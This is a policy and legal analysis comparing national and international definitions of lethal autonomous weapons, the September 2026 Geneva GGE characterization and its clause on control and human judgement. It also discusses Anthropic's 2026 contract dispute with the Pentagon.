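On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. It also ordered annual reviews, which put the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. *Defining Autonomy* proposes widening the definition to treat the whole "kill chain", the linked steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The definition could then cover software that proposes targets for people to approve. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest update. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense a week after the memorandum, worried that a quick revision might shorten testing or reduce the room for human judgment.

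Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. A law passed in 2023 requires the Secretary of Defense to report and explain any change to the directive within 30 days, and a later one requires annual reports on autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. A Senate committee approved more detailed rules in 2026, while the House version left more to the Pentagon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the legislation's passage through the full Congress was uncertain.

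### Definitions from Geneva, London and Paris

The ICRC uses a definition close to the American one. Its 2016 version covered any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The 2021 version keeps this criterion and adds that sensors and a target profile trigger the strike, so the user does not choose the specific target. Unlike the directive, this definition has no exception for mines.

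China's 2018 working paper listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon: it carries a lethal payload, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, cannot be terminated once started, kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets, and learns from its surroundings in ways that expand its abilities beyond what people expect. The definition seems to require all five. In 2022 China kept the list but used it to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It added a class of "acceptable" ones that stay under human control, comply with humanitarian law and can be suspended by a person at any time.

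France told the 2016 meeting in Geneva that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. It reserved the term for a mobile system with no link of any kind to the military chain of command, and expected such a system to be able to learn. By 2022 it had joined Germany and five other European states in proposing a two-tier approach, under which states would rule out weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions.

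Russia defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a fully autonomous unmanned device, "other than ordnance", that carries out combat and support missions without any involvement of an operator. It repeated this definition in its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General.

British doctrine of 2017 set a different kind of threshold, counting a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose its own course of action. A House of Lords committee complained the next year that this was out of step with most other governments. In 2022 the defence ministry changed its approach and declared unacceptable any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Another Lords committee asked for a working definition of autonomous weapons in 2023. The government declined to adopt one, although in 2017 it had considered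 working definitions an essential first step.

### Three weapons under nine definitions

The first weapon is a ship's gun like the Phalanx in automatic mode, with a crew that can switch it off. The second is a loitering munition, like Israel's Harpy, that searches an area for enemy radar signals and dives at their source. In this example, it has no data link after launch. The third is a small attack drone. Its operator picks out a military lorry on the video and locks the drone onto it. Jamming then cuts the link, and the drone finishes the attack alone.

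The table applies the definitions to these three weapons. The ICRC has long treated air-defence guns as autonomous weapons, but the other bodies that issued definitions did not necessarily classify each example themselves.

| Definition | Ship's gun | Radar-hunting munition | Drone that loses its link |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Autonomous and subject to senior review, unless an operator selects a particular radar | Semi-autonomous |
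| ICRC, 2021 | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous, because a person chose the lorry |
| China, 2018 | Not covered: the crew can stop it and it does not learn | Not covered: it attacks only radars and does not learn | Not covered: a person chose the lorry |
| China, 2022 | Acceptable if used lawfully | In neither class: it does not learn, but nobody can suspend it | In neither class once the link fails |
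| France, 2016 | Not covered: the crew supervises it | Probably not covered, although it has no link | Not covered: a person chose the lorry |
| France and partners, 2022 | Not ruled out if a responsible commander keeps control | Not ruled out if the commander sets adequate limits before launch | Not ruled out |
| Russia, 2024 | Not covered: the crew is involved | Not covered if a loitering munition is "ordnance" | Not covered: an operator is involved |
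| United Kingdom, 2017 | Not covered: it does not understand intent | Not covered, for the same reason | Not covered, for the same reason |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | No definition; acceptable with suitable human involvement | Depends on what people decided before launch | Probably acceptable, because a person chose the lorry |

Most of the disagreement over the gun and the radar-hunter comes from the word "autonomy". The United States and the ICRC apply it to two functions, selecting a target and attacking it, even if a person chose the area, loaded the ammunition and switched the weapon on. China, Russia and France (in 2016) apply it to the whole mission, so almost any human involvement can take a weapon out of the category. Britain's 2017 doctrine required something closer to understanding, and a radar-hunter does not understand why its commander wants the radar destroyed, however long it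 searches without help.

The American classification can also change while the hardware stays the same. If intelligence has located one enemy radar and the crew launches the munition so that it will probably encounter only that radar, the directive classifies it as semi-autonomous. If the crew sends it to attack whatever radar switches on in the area, it is autonomous. The drone's classification changes too if its software may choose another vehicle when the lorry has driven off. A person then no longer selects the target, and both the United States and the ICRC would classify the drone as autonomous. An inspector might find that software by examining the drone, but could not determine the crew's tactics by examining the radar-hunting munition.

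Lethality makes less difference than the CCW's title for these weapons suggests. China's 2018 test for lethality concerned the payload, and all three weapons carry enough explosive or ammunition to kill. If lethality depended on the intended target instead, the definition would mostly exclude the gun, which fires at missiles, and would exclude the radar-hunter, which aims at equipment, even though a radar usually has a crew. The directive avoids this problem by covering non-lethal force too. A definition limited to killing would also leave out damage to civilian property, which attackers must spare.

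None of the three weapons needs to learn during its mission. A drone like the V2U may use a model that engineers trained on thousands of images before launch and then left unchanged. China's 2018 paper described a weapon that keeps learning in the field and exceeds human expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon, because they could not rely on its tests. The US directive does not use learning to decide whether a weapon is autonomous, but it requires a new review if the weapon's algorithms change substantially.

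The examples also differ in whether anyone can stop the weapon once it is in use. The ship's crew can cease fire, but nobody can call back the radar-hunter, or the drone after its link fails. The 2018 Chinese list excluded any weapon that could be stopped, so a manufacturer could have escaped the definition by adding an off switch. The US directive counts a weapon as autonomous whether or not it can be stopped, and uses supervision only to decide whether some defensive systems can skip the review. The lack of a recall function also doesn't show that a weapon chooses its own targets, because an ordinary artillery shell can't be recalled either.

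### What a narrow definition does to a ban

No weapon known to be in service meets all five of China's 2018 conditions. The French paper of the same period said explicitly that it described future systems, and no weapon in use in 2017 met the threshold Britain set that year. Russia's definition excludes ordnance, which probably rules out loitering munitions, including Russia's own V2U, regardless of what their software does. A treaty that banned only the weapons covered by any of these definitions would not require an army to give up anything it has.

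The definition China had submitted helps explain its position in April 2018, when its delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. Under that definition, the ban would not have required China to give up any existing weapon. Much of the ban would also have repeated existing law. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and a weapon that kills regardless of its target could hardly be used for any other kind. The ban might still have had some value in discouraging research into such a weapon, but it would not have covered the loitering munitions that worry campaigners now.

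A broad definition, by contrast, can cover too many weapons to be the basis for a ban. Banning everything the ICRC calls an autonomous weapon would take the Phalanx off warships, which the ICRC does not propose. It uses the definition to identify weapons that need rules, then proposes to prohibit some and restrict the rest. The United States also starts with a broad class but sorts the weapons by internal review. The breadth of a definition is therefore a poor guide to how strict its author wants the law to be.

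The boundary also doesn't match the legal problems very well. The drone that loses its link falls outside nearly every definition in the table because a person chose the lorry. Yet the attacker cannot call off the strike if a bus stops beside the lorry during the last ten seconds. Whether the operator took all feasible precautions then depends on how foreseeable the jamming and the bus were, and calling the drone "semi-autonomous" does not help to answer that.

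### A contract dispute over autonomous weapons

The same contrast between a forbidden category and a general duty to obey the law appeared in an American contract dispute in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post, reports that the company loosened its terms for national security work but kept prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February.

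Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, allowed that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but the company's stated objection was that today's leading AI systems were, in his words, "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The Congressional Research Service found no public sign that the Pentagon was using Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was about whether to permit a possible use.

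On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude in the department's systems presented a "significant supply chain risk", and the department ordered its removal. The appeals court in Washington said in an April order, reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that the refused permissions had prompted this decision. Anthropic faced two designations under different laws, so it challenged the government in two courts. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set one designation aside, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's record as "slim".

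The appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September, ruling two to one against Anthropic. It found that Hegseth had not exceeded "any limits on his authority" under the relevant statute or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority read "supply chain risk" to include a supplier's power to restrict how its product works, even when the supplier has good intentions. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute was aimed at subversive and deceptive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits on use. The case concerned procurement law, and the ruling did not decide when an autonomous weapon is lawful.

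The scope of Anthropic's limit depended on what "lethal autonomous warfare" means. A supervised ship's gun is autonomous under the directive's definition, but it would not count under the Congressional Research Service's usage, which reserves "full autonomy" for weapons with no human supervisor. Neither usage would include the drone that finishes its attack on a chosen lorry. The French definition of 2016 would have limited the prohibition to weapons that do not yet exist.

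The Pentagon's term, "any lawful use", needed no such boundary, and it would apply to an unlawful strike whether a person had approved it or a machine had selected it. But the term permits whatever the law permits, and where the law is unclear about how much a person must decide, the department would in practice apply its own reading first. The directive adds safeguards, but the department can revise them or waive the senior review.

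A lawful-use clause could in principle cover Amodei's objection. If a model is too unreliable to tell a military lorry from a civilian one, an attack that depends on it may be unlawful even without a separate ban on autonomy. Anthropic and the Pentagon could agree on that rule and still disagree about whether a particular model was reliable enough. Anthropic's contract terms would have let it rule out that use in advance, while "any lawful use" left the assessment to the military.

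## The description of autonomous weapons agreed in Geneva in September 2026

Governments with very different national definitions accepted a common description of autonomous weapons on 4 September 2026, when the GGE adopted its report by consensus. The group calls the description, in paragraph 25, a characterization to avoid presenting it as a final definition. The description itself neither bans nor permits anything, but the prohibitions and duties in later paragraphs, including paragraph 36 on control and human judgement, concern only weapons that fit it. Small differences in its wording could therefore determine which weapons a future treaty would cover.

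### Three years of drafts

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a draft known as the rolling text at its second session of 2024 and revised it as governments commented. He presented the result to a preparatory meeting the week after the adoption. In the transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he counted thirty days of formal sessions over three years and many informal consultations.

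By November 2024 the group had provisionally agreed on an opening sentence (reproduced in Congressional Research Service, 2025), but the agreement did not last. At the September 2025 session the chair issued a revised characterization on Wednesday, more suggestions on Thursday and a paper on the weapons' "critical functions" on Friday (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reported that delegations also discussed wording from the ICRC that Friday. At the same session Brazil said, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was already good enough to negotiate on. A year later, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) recorded that support had grown.

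The chair produced another version on 5 June 2026, a draft report in July and further suggestions in August. When the last session opened on 31 August, he told delegations they had the room for only thirty more hours. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of that day's debate, shows that his one new suggestion for paragraph 25 was to add "specific". Delegations argued about the paragraph all morning. On 3 September he circulated a revised report but asked them to leave paragraph 25 alone because he was still thinking about it, according to the United Nations transcript for that day. The next day, a Friday, he stopped the clock, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and called everyone back for 7.30 p.m. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign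 minister announced the agreement on Saturday.

### What changed after December 2025

Paragraph 25 describes a weapon and accompanying technology that together can find, choose and attack a target with deadly effect without an operator intervening. The table compares the paragraph with the draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The right-hand column's entries for the three sub-paragraphs follow the explanations the chair and delegates gave in the final week.

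| Element | Draft of December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" | "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" |
| Tasks | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Deadly effect | Not in the opening sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
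| Missing person | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |
| Choices made beforehand (a) | A system stays in if an operator sets the parameters of its targets | A system stays in if people set potential targets or their characteristics, but is out if those behind the attack determine the specific target or group |
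| Non-lethal use (b) | A system stays in if its users only damage objects or injure people | The same principle: a system that is able to kill stays in, however its users employ it |
| Later changes (c) | States may modify the description and exclude some types of system | The description does not prejudge future understandings; the late-August draft also mentioned including more types |

Aurel Sari asks whether the Geneva description is "Consensus Without Agreement" in the subtitle of *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Sari considers the description a mixed success because it leaves open key questions that are likely to return in any negotiations. One way to test this is to take two rival readings of each disputed phrase and check whether the wording rules out either. If it rules out neither,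 the governments have agreed on a phrase but may still disagree about which weapons it covers.

### Where the weapon ends

A modern strike may depend on a surveillance drone, a computer in a command post and a launcher many kilometres away. Russia wanted the description to cover such dispersed systems as well as single devices. But weapons take in a great deal of outside information, and Israel feared that the phrase "functionally integrated" would make the sources of that information part of the weapon. The United States also disliked the phrase and wanted to make clear that the system as a whole, rather than its individual components, performs the three tasks.

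The chair replaced it with "operating together", which he said had the same meaning but avoided a term that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. The older phrase suggested that a component belonged to the system only if the weapon could not work without it. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not be part of the system, because the battery can fire without it. "Operating together" could also describe a network in which the sensor that finds the target changes from day to day, so that nobody can say in advance which equipment makes up the weapon. Sari adds that, on a literal reading, a sensor might count merely because it could contribute to a strike. A state might then have to review it as a weapon under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I.

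That last step goes further than the words require. Under paragraph 25, the combination has to be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, so a sensor on its own is not an autonomous weapon. The weather station is probably not part of one either, since a forecast does not help to identify a target. The surveillance drone is harder to classify. If it passes coordinates to a launcher, one government could call it part of the autonomous weapon and another could call it a source of information. Sari's complaint about "operating together" is justified, because the phrase allows both readings.

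### Intervention by an operator

The December draft specified that human intervention was absent from "the execution of these tasks", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The June version, which Sari quoted in the working paper on target selection, no longer contained those words. Without them, a government could try to argue that a ship's gun falls outside the description because its crew intervene merely by switching it on and watching over it.

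The remaining words make that argument difficult, because the gun only has to be capable of doing the three tasks without an operator's intervention, and it is, whether or not the crew are watching. Sub-paragraph (a) also rules out the argument that people intervened when they programmed the target profile. The description therefore appears to include supervised defensive guns, although Norway noted that some delegations had wanted to exclude them. Norway did not mind including them, because a weapon can fit the description without being prohibited.

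The description also leaves out several conditions that governments once included in their own definitions. China required in 2018 that the weapon learn during its mission, and Britain required in 2017 that it understand its commander's intent. The description requires neither, and it allows a link to the chain of command, which France ruled out in 2016. Russia's national definition exempts ordnance, but the description's opening sentence does not. Its wording rules out the narrower reading on all these points, so the governments agreed on substance as well as wording.

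### The dispute over "identify"

The 2024 wording covered a weapon that could "identify and/or select" a target and then engage it, so a weapon that engaged targets needed to do only one of the first two tasks. In 2025 the word "identify" was removed from the draft and then restored. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes an online meeting in January at which the chair explained to observers why the word had been restored. By then the draft required a weapon to identify, select and engage a target.

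A definition that requires a weapon to perform more tasks covers fewer weapons. The ICRC's definition and the Pentagon's directive each require two, selecting a target and attacking it. Suppose intelligence staff study images of a depot, identify twelve vehicles as military, and send a drone that decides by itself which four to hit. The drone selects and attacks targets, so it meets the two-task test, and it also met the 2024 wording. Under the three-task version, which adds identifying the target, its makers could argue that people did the identifying and that the drone is therefore not an autonomous weapon.

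The effect of adding the verb "identify" depends on what it means for a machine to identify something. If it only means matching sensor readings to a target profile, almost every weapon that selects its own targets also identifies them, and the verb changes little. If it means recognizing what an object is, a crude weapon that fires at anything warm would fall outside the description because it distinguishes targets so poorly. South Africa proposed "positively identify", hoping to require some reliability. Norway replied that a weapon unable to do this gave more reason for concern. The final text omits "positively", but its opening sentence does not define "identify", so both meanings remain possible.

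Norway called the three-task list a big concession. It had accepted the list because the December draft added that a weapon still fits the description even if an operator sets the parameters of its targets. That addition ensured that the description covered the most important case, in which a person writes the target profile and the machine finds whatever matches it.

### A class of targets or a specific group

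The June version added a second sentence, which excludes a system from the description when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Brazil understood this sentence as meant to exclude "fire-and-forget" munitions, which steer themselves after a person aims them at a chosen target. Norway thought the new sentence made the text a marked step back.

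The word "group" was a problem because, as Pakistan pointed out, soldiers normally identify groups by their characteristics. If "all tanks of this type" counts as a group that people have determined, a munition that roams a wide area looking for such tanks is no longer an autonomous weapon, and the second sentence cancels the first. The ICRC (2026) had called the July draft's description "workable and principled" and asked states not to narrow it. At the session it proposed "group of specific targets", so that each object in the group would have to be specific. The chair preferred "specific group of targets", because the ICRC's word order would make every member of the group a separate target. Israel and China thought the first sentence was unclear, and China wanted to delete it in case it covered ordinary missiles. The chair warned that removing either sentence would undo the text.

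He tried to settle the question hours before the adoption by recording how the group understood the phrase, according to a United Nations transcript. Under that understanding, a specific group is one that the people behind the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of objects and the system works out which of them to attack, the description still covers the system. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction.

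Under this understanding, a commander who has seen twelve armoured vehicles in a valley and sends a munition after them has chosen a specific group, while one who has seen none and sends it to search the valley for armoured vehicles has chosen a class. The words "specific group" alone could perhaps be stretched to cover both cases, but the chair's explanation excludes the second. The explanation has some weight because he invited comments on it and no delegation disputed it, though a government that later wants a wider exemption may say that it agreed to the paragraph and not to the chair's remarks.

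Brazil described a munition that a person directs at one specific target and that then searches for it for hours or days. By the time it strikes, the surroundings may have changed so much that the person's original choice provides little control. Brazil wanted to exempt a system only if people had also determined the time and circumstances of the attack, and Switzerland supported the idea. The chair's recorded understanding did not address time, so a munition sent after one known lorry appears to be outside the description whether it flies for ten minutes or two days.

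### The dispute over "lethal"

The CCW has always called these weapons lethal, but humanitarian law has no special category of lethal weapons, as Austria and France pointed out. The December draft therefore left the word undefined and added that a system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon even if its users only destroy objects or injure people with it.

Several military powers wanted a narrower description. Russia asked for a reference to causing a person's death, arguing that the description would otherwise cover attacks on infrastructure and exceed the group's mandate. The United States, India and Israel preferred to add "with lethal force". China wanted the description to cover only systems designed to kill people and capable of doing so. India and Israel also favoured a test based on what a weapon is designed to do, although India said this was not a red line.

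Norway gave the fullest reply, arguing that if a weapon counts as lethal only when somebody dies, nobody can classify it until after it has fired. A test of design intent would be no better, because intent is hard to prove and makers design most weapons to produce a physical effect that has several uses. Such a test would also in practice limit the description to weapons for attacking people, excluding munitions that target radars.

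The final text puts loss of life in the opening sentence, as Russia and the others had asked, but requires only that a system be "capable of" causing it. The chair recorded that these words apply to everything after them, including the manner of the attack. He added that the group had considered tests based on a system's design purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. The radar-hunting munition therefore fits the description even if it hits an unattended radar and nobody dies.

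The reference to loss of life now excludes very little, because almost anything that carries explosives or fires bullets can kill. It may leave out only devices such as a drone that jams radios or catches other drones in a net. The governments that wanted the opening sentence to mention lethality got the words they asked for, but the description still covers most of what their opponents wanted it to cover.

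### What governments thought they had agreed to

Türkiye put its reading on record before the text was finally adopted without a vote. It considered paragraph 25 a description that did not prejudge future understandings, and it joined the consensus on the basis that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations. It also said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty or the basis for one.

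At the preparatory meeting a week later, the United States called the characterization a flexible and clear account of what distinguishes these weapons from others, and noted that the group had long failed to agree on one. Italy valued its breadth because states could refine it while negotiating an instrument. Austria was less pleased with the report as a whole. It complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but still wanted the elements to serve as the basis for a negotiating mandate. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly concluded that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

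Türkiye and Austria disagree about what the description is for, so they can reach opposite conclusions even if they read "identify" and "lethal" the same way. Sub-paragraph (c) made the description easier for both to accept, because either can ask to change it later. Norway saw a risk in this and argued for starting with a broad description, since states find it easier to narrow a definition during negotiations than to widen it.

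The answer to Sari's question about consensus therefore varies across the text. The governments did not settle where a networked weapon begins and ends, and they relied on the chair's explanation to distinguish a group from a class. But they rejected several narrow definitions that would have excluded existing weapons. Russia may have found the broader description easier to accept because it imposed no new duties. At the preparatory meeting, Russia welcomed the report and repeated that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

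## The Geneva clause on control and human judgement

Paragraph 25 describes weapons that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator intervening. The same report treats "control and human judgement" over these weapons as necessary. Governments therefore had to explain how people can control weapons that are defined by acting without human intervention. They argued about this all Tuesday afternoon in the group's last week, and the chair also set aside two evenings for it.

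### From a prohibition to a need

An early draft made control a condition of using the weapon at all. According to Digital Watch, the version of 8 November 2024 included a ban on using autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". An army that launched a weapon without enough control would have broken this rule even if the weapon hit only enemy soldiers.

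The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 no longer contained the ban. It stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. This made control a means of complying with other rules, so a government could argue that any lawful strike must have involved enough control. The chair had also moved the clause from the part of the draft that restated existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. By contrast, this move suggested that the clause added something to existing law.

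The July 2026 draft report dropped "context-appropriate" but kept "human judgement and control". According to Norway, it made clear that the phrase did not necessarily mean constant direct human control. Belgium reminded the group that the phrase was already a compromise for the many governments that had originally asked for meaningful human control. The session's programme, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists a side event about "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

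In August the chair suggested reversing the order to "control and human judgement", so that "human" describes only the judgement. Israel supported the change because the older phrase encouraged people to infer a duty of ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. Britain thought that control exercised by people was only one part of the wider set of controls that armed forces need. According to the United Nations transcript of the Tuesday debate, Pakistan objected that the new order could suggest that a machine might control itself. It argued that only people can limit the area, set the target profile or decide to switch the weapon off. Finland gave some grounds for this concern that afternoon when it described how a weapon's onboard intelligence and "self-control" could abort an attack.

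The chair's next sentence partly met this objection by specifying that humans exercise the control. Greece accepted the new order for that reason, but Human Rights Watch (2026) still recommended putting "human" before both words. The adopted report kept the reversed order. France said afterwards that the report reaffirmed that humans exercise control over these weapons, which makes the reading Pakistan feared hard to defend.

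### Control before the attack or during it

In 2025 the chair submitted a background paper, listed by Reaching Critical Will, on human judgement and control and the weapons' "critical functions", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging a target. The difficulty is deciding when people must exercise control. If they must do so while the weapon performs these functions, the requirement amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons, because none could meet it. If they can do so beforehand, a commander may be able to meet the requirement by setting suitable limits before launch.

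The ICRC avoided the dilemma by arguing that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. It agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that the law does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself. For example, a commander who cannot steer a munition can still limit its effects by using it in an empty valley and keeping its flight short.

The chair's August wording allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined that the attack would comply with humanitarian law, based on its anticipated effects. Israel feared that this condition would require a human determination for each use, which in its view the law does not require. Norway feared that a single determination before launch would always be enough, although Article 57 of Additional Protocol I also requires constant care to spare civilians, and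 therefore a new assessment when circumstances change. Pakistan added that a state could satisfy the paragraph by making the determination in good faith, even if it had little ability to restrain the weapon afterwards.

Ireland proposed that people must also keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Suppose a commander sends a munition with no data link to spend an hour searching a valley for armoured vehicles, and a column of refugees enters the valley after forty minutes. The commander's judgement at launch might be sufficient under the chair's wording, but Ireland's would apparently require a way to act on a changed judgement, which this munition lacks.

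Singapore replied that an air-defence system has only seconds to act and that Ireland's condition seemed to contradict the notion of autonomy. Norway thought Singapore was reading too much into the proposal. In its view, people would have to be able to apply a judgement to the weapon only when the law required them to make one. The ship's gun would probably meet that requirement, but the munition in the valley might not. Finland preferred to delete the words about the whole operation, because every weapon has a point after which nobody can stop it.

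The adopted report keeps "directly or indirectly", according to Italy's statement in the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting a week later. This wording largely settles when people must exercise control. They may do so in advance, by choosing the place, time limit and target profile, and do not always have to intervene while the weapon selects and engages targets. It is less clear whether they must remain able to intervene. Ireland did not include its proposal among the losses it listed at that meeting, but no one, including Ireland, claimed such a duty as a gain.

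### The measures one by one

After the general clause, the drafts listed measures for putting it into practice. The table compares the December draft with the wording that delegates debated on 1 September. The last column relies on the chair's explanations and on governments' statements after the adoption, which described what was lost in more detail than the measures that remained.

| Measure | December 2025 | 1 September 2026 | Outcome |
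|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | A responsible chain of command, a person who assesses the legal obligations, and due regard for ethics | The same elements | Still present on 3 September, as a separate item; Ireland, Panama and Cuba later reported the loss of ethical considerations |
| Effects | Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects | Those responsible can limit the effects | Weaker than in December; no government reported its deletion |
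| Limits on the operation | Types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Types of targets, duration and area | The chair removed the number of engagements in August; no government reported its return |
| Mission parameters | The system cannot significantly change them without human intervention, including through real-time learning | The system cannot substantially change them unless a person makes or authorizes the change | Norway and France reported its absence |
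| Deactivation | People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself | People can deactivate or neutralize it in time | No government reported its deletion |

The December draft included a sixth measure that confined the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects, but by September this was no longer a separate item. The ICRC wanted the group to restore a stricter limit on targets.

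The United States considered three measures always necessary under existing law: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It wanted the assessment to include expected civilian deaths and damage. It also asked for firmer wording than the chair's "can", because the law requires people to limit a weapon's effects, not just to be able to. China wanted to keep only the limit on types of targets, arguing that limits on scale, duration and area were too restrictive for the variety of situations in battle.

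The number of engagements is how many times a weapon may strike before somebody has to authorize it again. The chair's wording dropped the explicit limit on this number and treated it as part of the "scale of operation", a cut that Denmark welcomed. Norway accepted that the broader term covered the limit, but Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it stated explicitly again because that gave more concrete guidance. The limit is also relevant to a problem Roff and Moyes raised in 2016, that a military might treat a long series of strikes as one attack. If a drone is authorized to hit only three lorries, a person has to make a new decision before it hits a fourth, even if the military calls the whole series one attack.

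The measure on mission parameters was the most specific to software that can revise its own task. The United States saw practical and legal problems with it. China thought it might imply constant human control, and Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate humanitarian law. Belgium found the chair's wording too loose because it let any human authorize a change, perhaps even an employee of the manufacturer, and wanted to specify a person operating the system.

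This measure seems to have been dropped within hours of the adoption. On Friday 4 September, Türkiye said it understood that paragraph 36(d) did not preclude autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person had already authorized. The statement is in the United Nations transcript of the session held before the chair stopped the clock. A week later, Norway listed human authorization of changes to mission and target parameters among the measures that had not reached "sufficient maturity", and France listed limits on such changes among the missing elements. Türkiye had prepared its statement in advance, so the measure may have been dropped slightly earlier than the statement suggests.

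On deactivation, the United States objected to the phrase "in a timely manner" because humanitarian law does not set time limits in the abstract. It preferred a duty, where feasible, to neutralize a weapon that no longer served its military purpose, an idea it took from the CCW's rules on mines. It also suggested a measure to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement where feasible, partly in response to Ireland's worry about long gaps between a person's judgement and the strike. Under such a measure, a commander whose drone had a working link might have to use it when the refugees appeared, but an army would not necessarily have to give every munition a link.

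### Required, optional or neither

Governments disagreed about the status of the list even more than about its contents. Israel wanted to introduce it with "can include, where appropriate". Australia could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances, and Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Bangladesh found even the chair's wording too permissive and warned that it could make essential safeguards optional. The ICRC considered all the measures necessary and noted that they were already modest because they did not specify how long a weapon may operate or how large an area it may search.

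Norway called the chair's introductory words "quite clever" because they made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan wanted a mandatory list but could accept the chair's wording, provided that nobody made the list explicitly optional. The compromise kept the text under negotiation but left a commander unsure whether a missing time limit breaks a rule or only departs from good practice.

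Other parts of the report also supported human control less than they had in earlier drafts. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had described requirements for predictability and reliability as essential to meaningful human control. Norway, Brazil and Ireland reported that the final text left out predictability, reliability and traceability. Brazil and the ICRC said that it also dropped the earlier drafts' prohibition on using weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires.

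The existing ban on indiscriminate attacks still applies despite these deletions. Panama similarly said that nobody could interpret the report's non-binding elements in a way that was incompatible with existing prohibitions. But it remains unclear how the ban applies to a weapon that chooses its own targets, which the report could have explained.

### What governments say they accepted

Türkiye's recorded reading is the narrowest. In its view, the references to control and human judgement did not create a legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It read each "must" in the text as reflecting each state's own existing obligations. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it did not accept that these formulations necessarily reflect customary law binding on all states.

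Russia called human control an important element in ensuring compliance, but said states should decide its specific forms and methods. Austria warned at the same meeting against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Both can cite the clause in support, because the word "indirectly" leaves states a wide choice of methods. Austria also regretted that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama regretted the lack of measures on how to apply human judgement and control in practice, and Mexico would have liked a clearer definition of the two terms.

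The United States was much more satisfied. It said the group had made "tremendous progress in elaborating the human element" and praised the paragraphs for explaining how control, judgement and the measures relate. Its approval is unsurprising, because it had long preferred "judgment" to "control" and the final phrase attaches "human" to judgement. The clause is also compatible with the Pentagon's directive, because it lets people exercise control before the weapon selects its targets.

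The same American statement nevertheless referred to "the necessity for control and human judgment in upholding compliance" with humanitarian law. Lawyers disagree about whether the law regulates only effects or also requires people to make certain evaluations themselves. If human judgement is always necessary for compliance, a strike that involved none would be unlawful even if it hit the right target. Türkiye's reading does not exclude this, because a clause can describe what existing law requires without adding to it. A government could still reply that programming the weapon well supplied all the judgement needed. The clause therefore gives some support to the second view, but it does not specify which evaluations a person must make or when.

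### Whether a list can replace a definition

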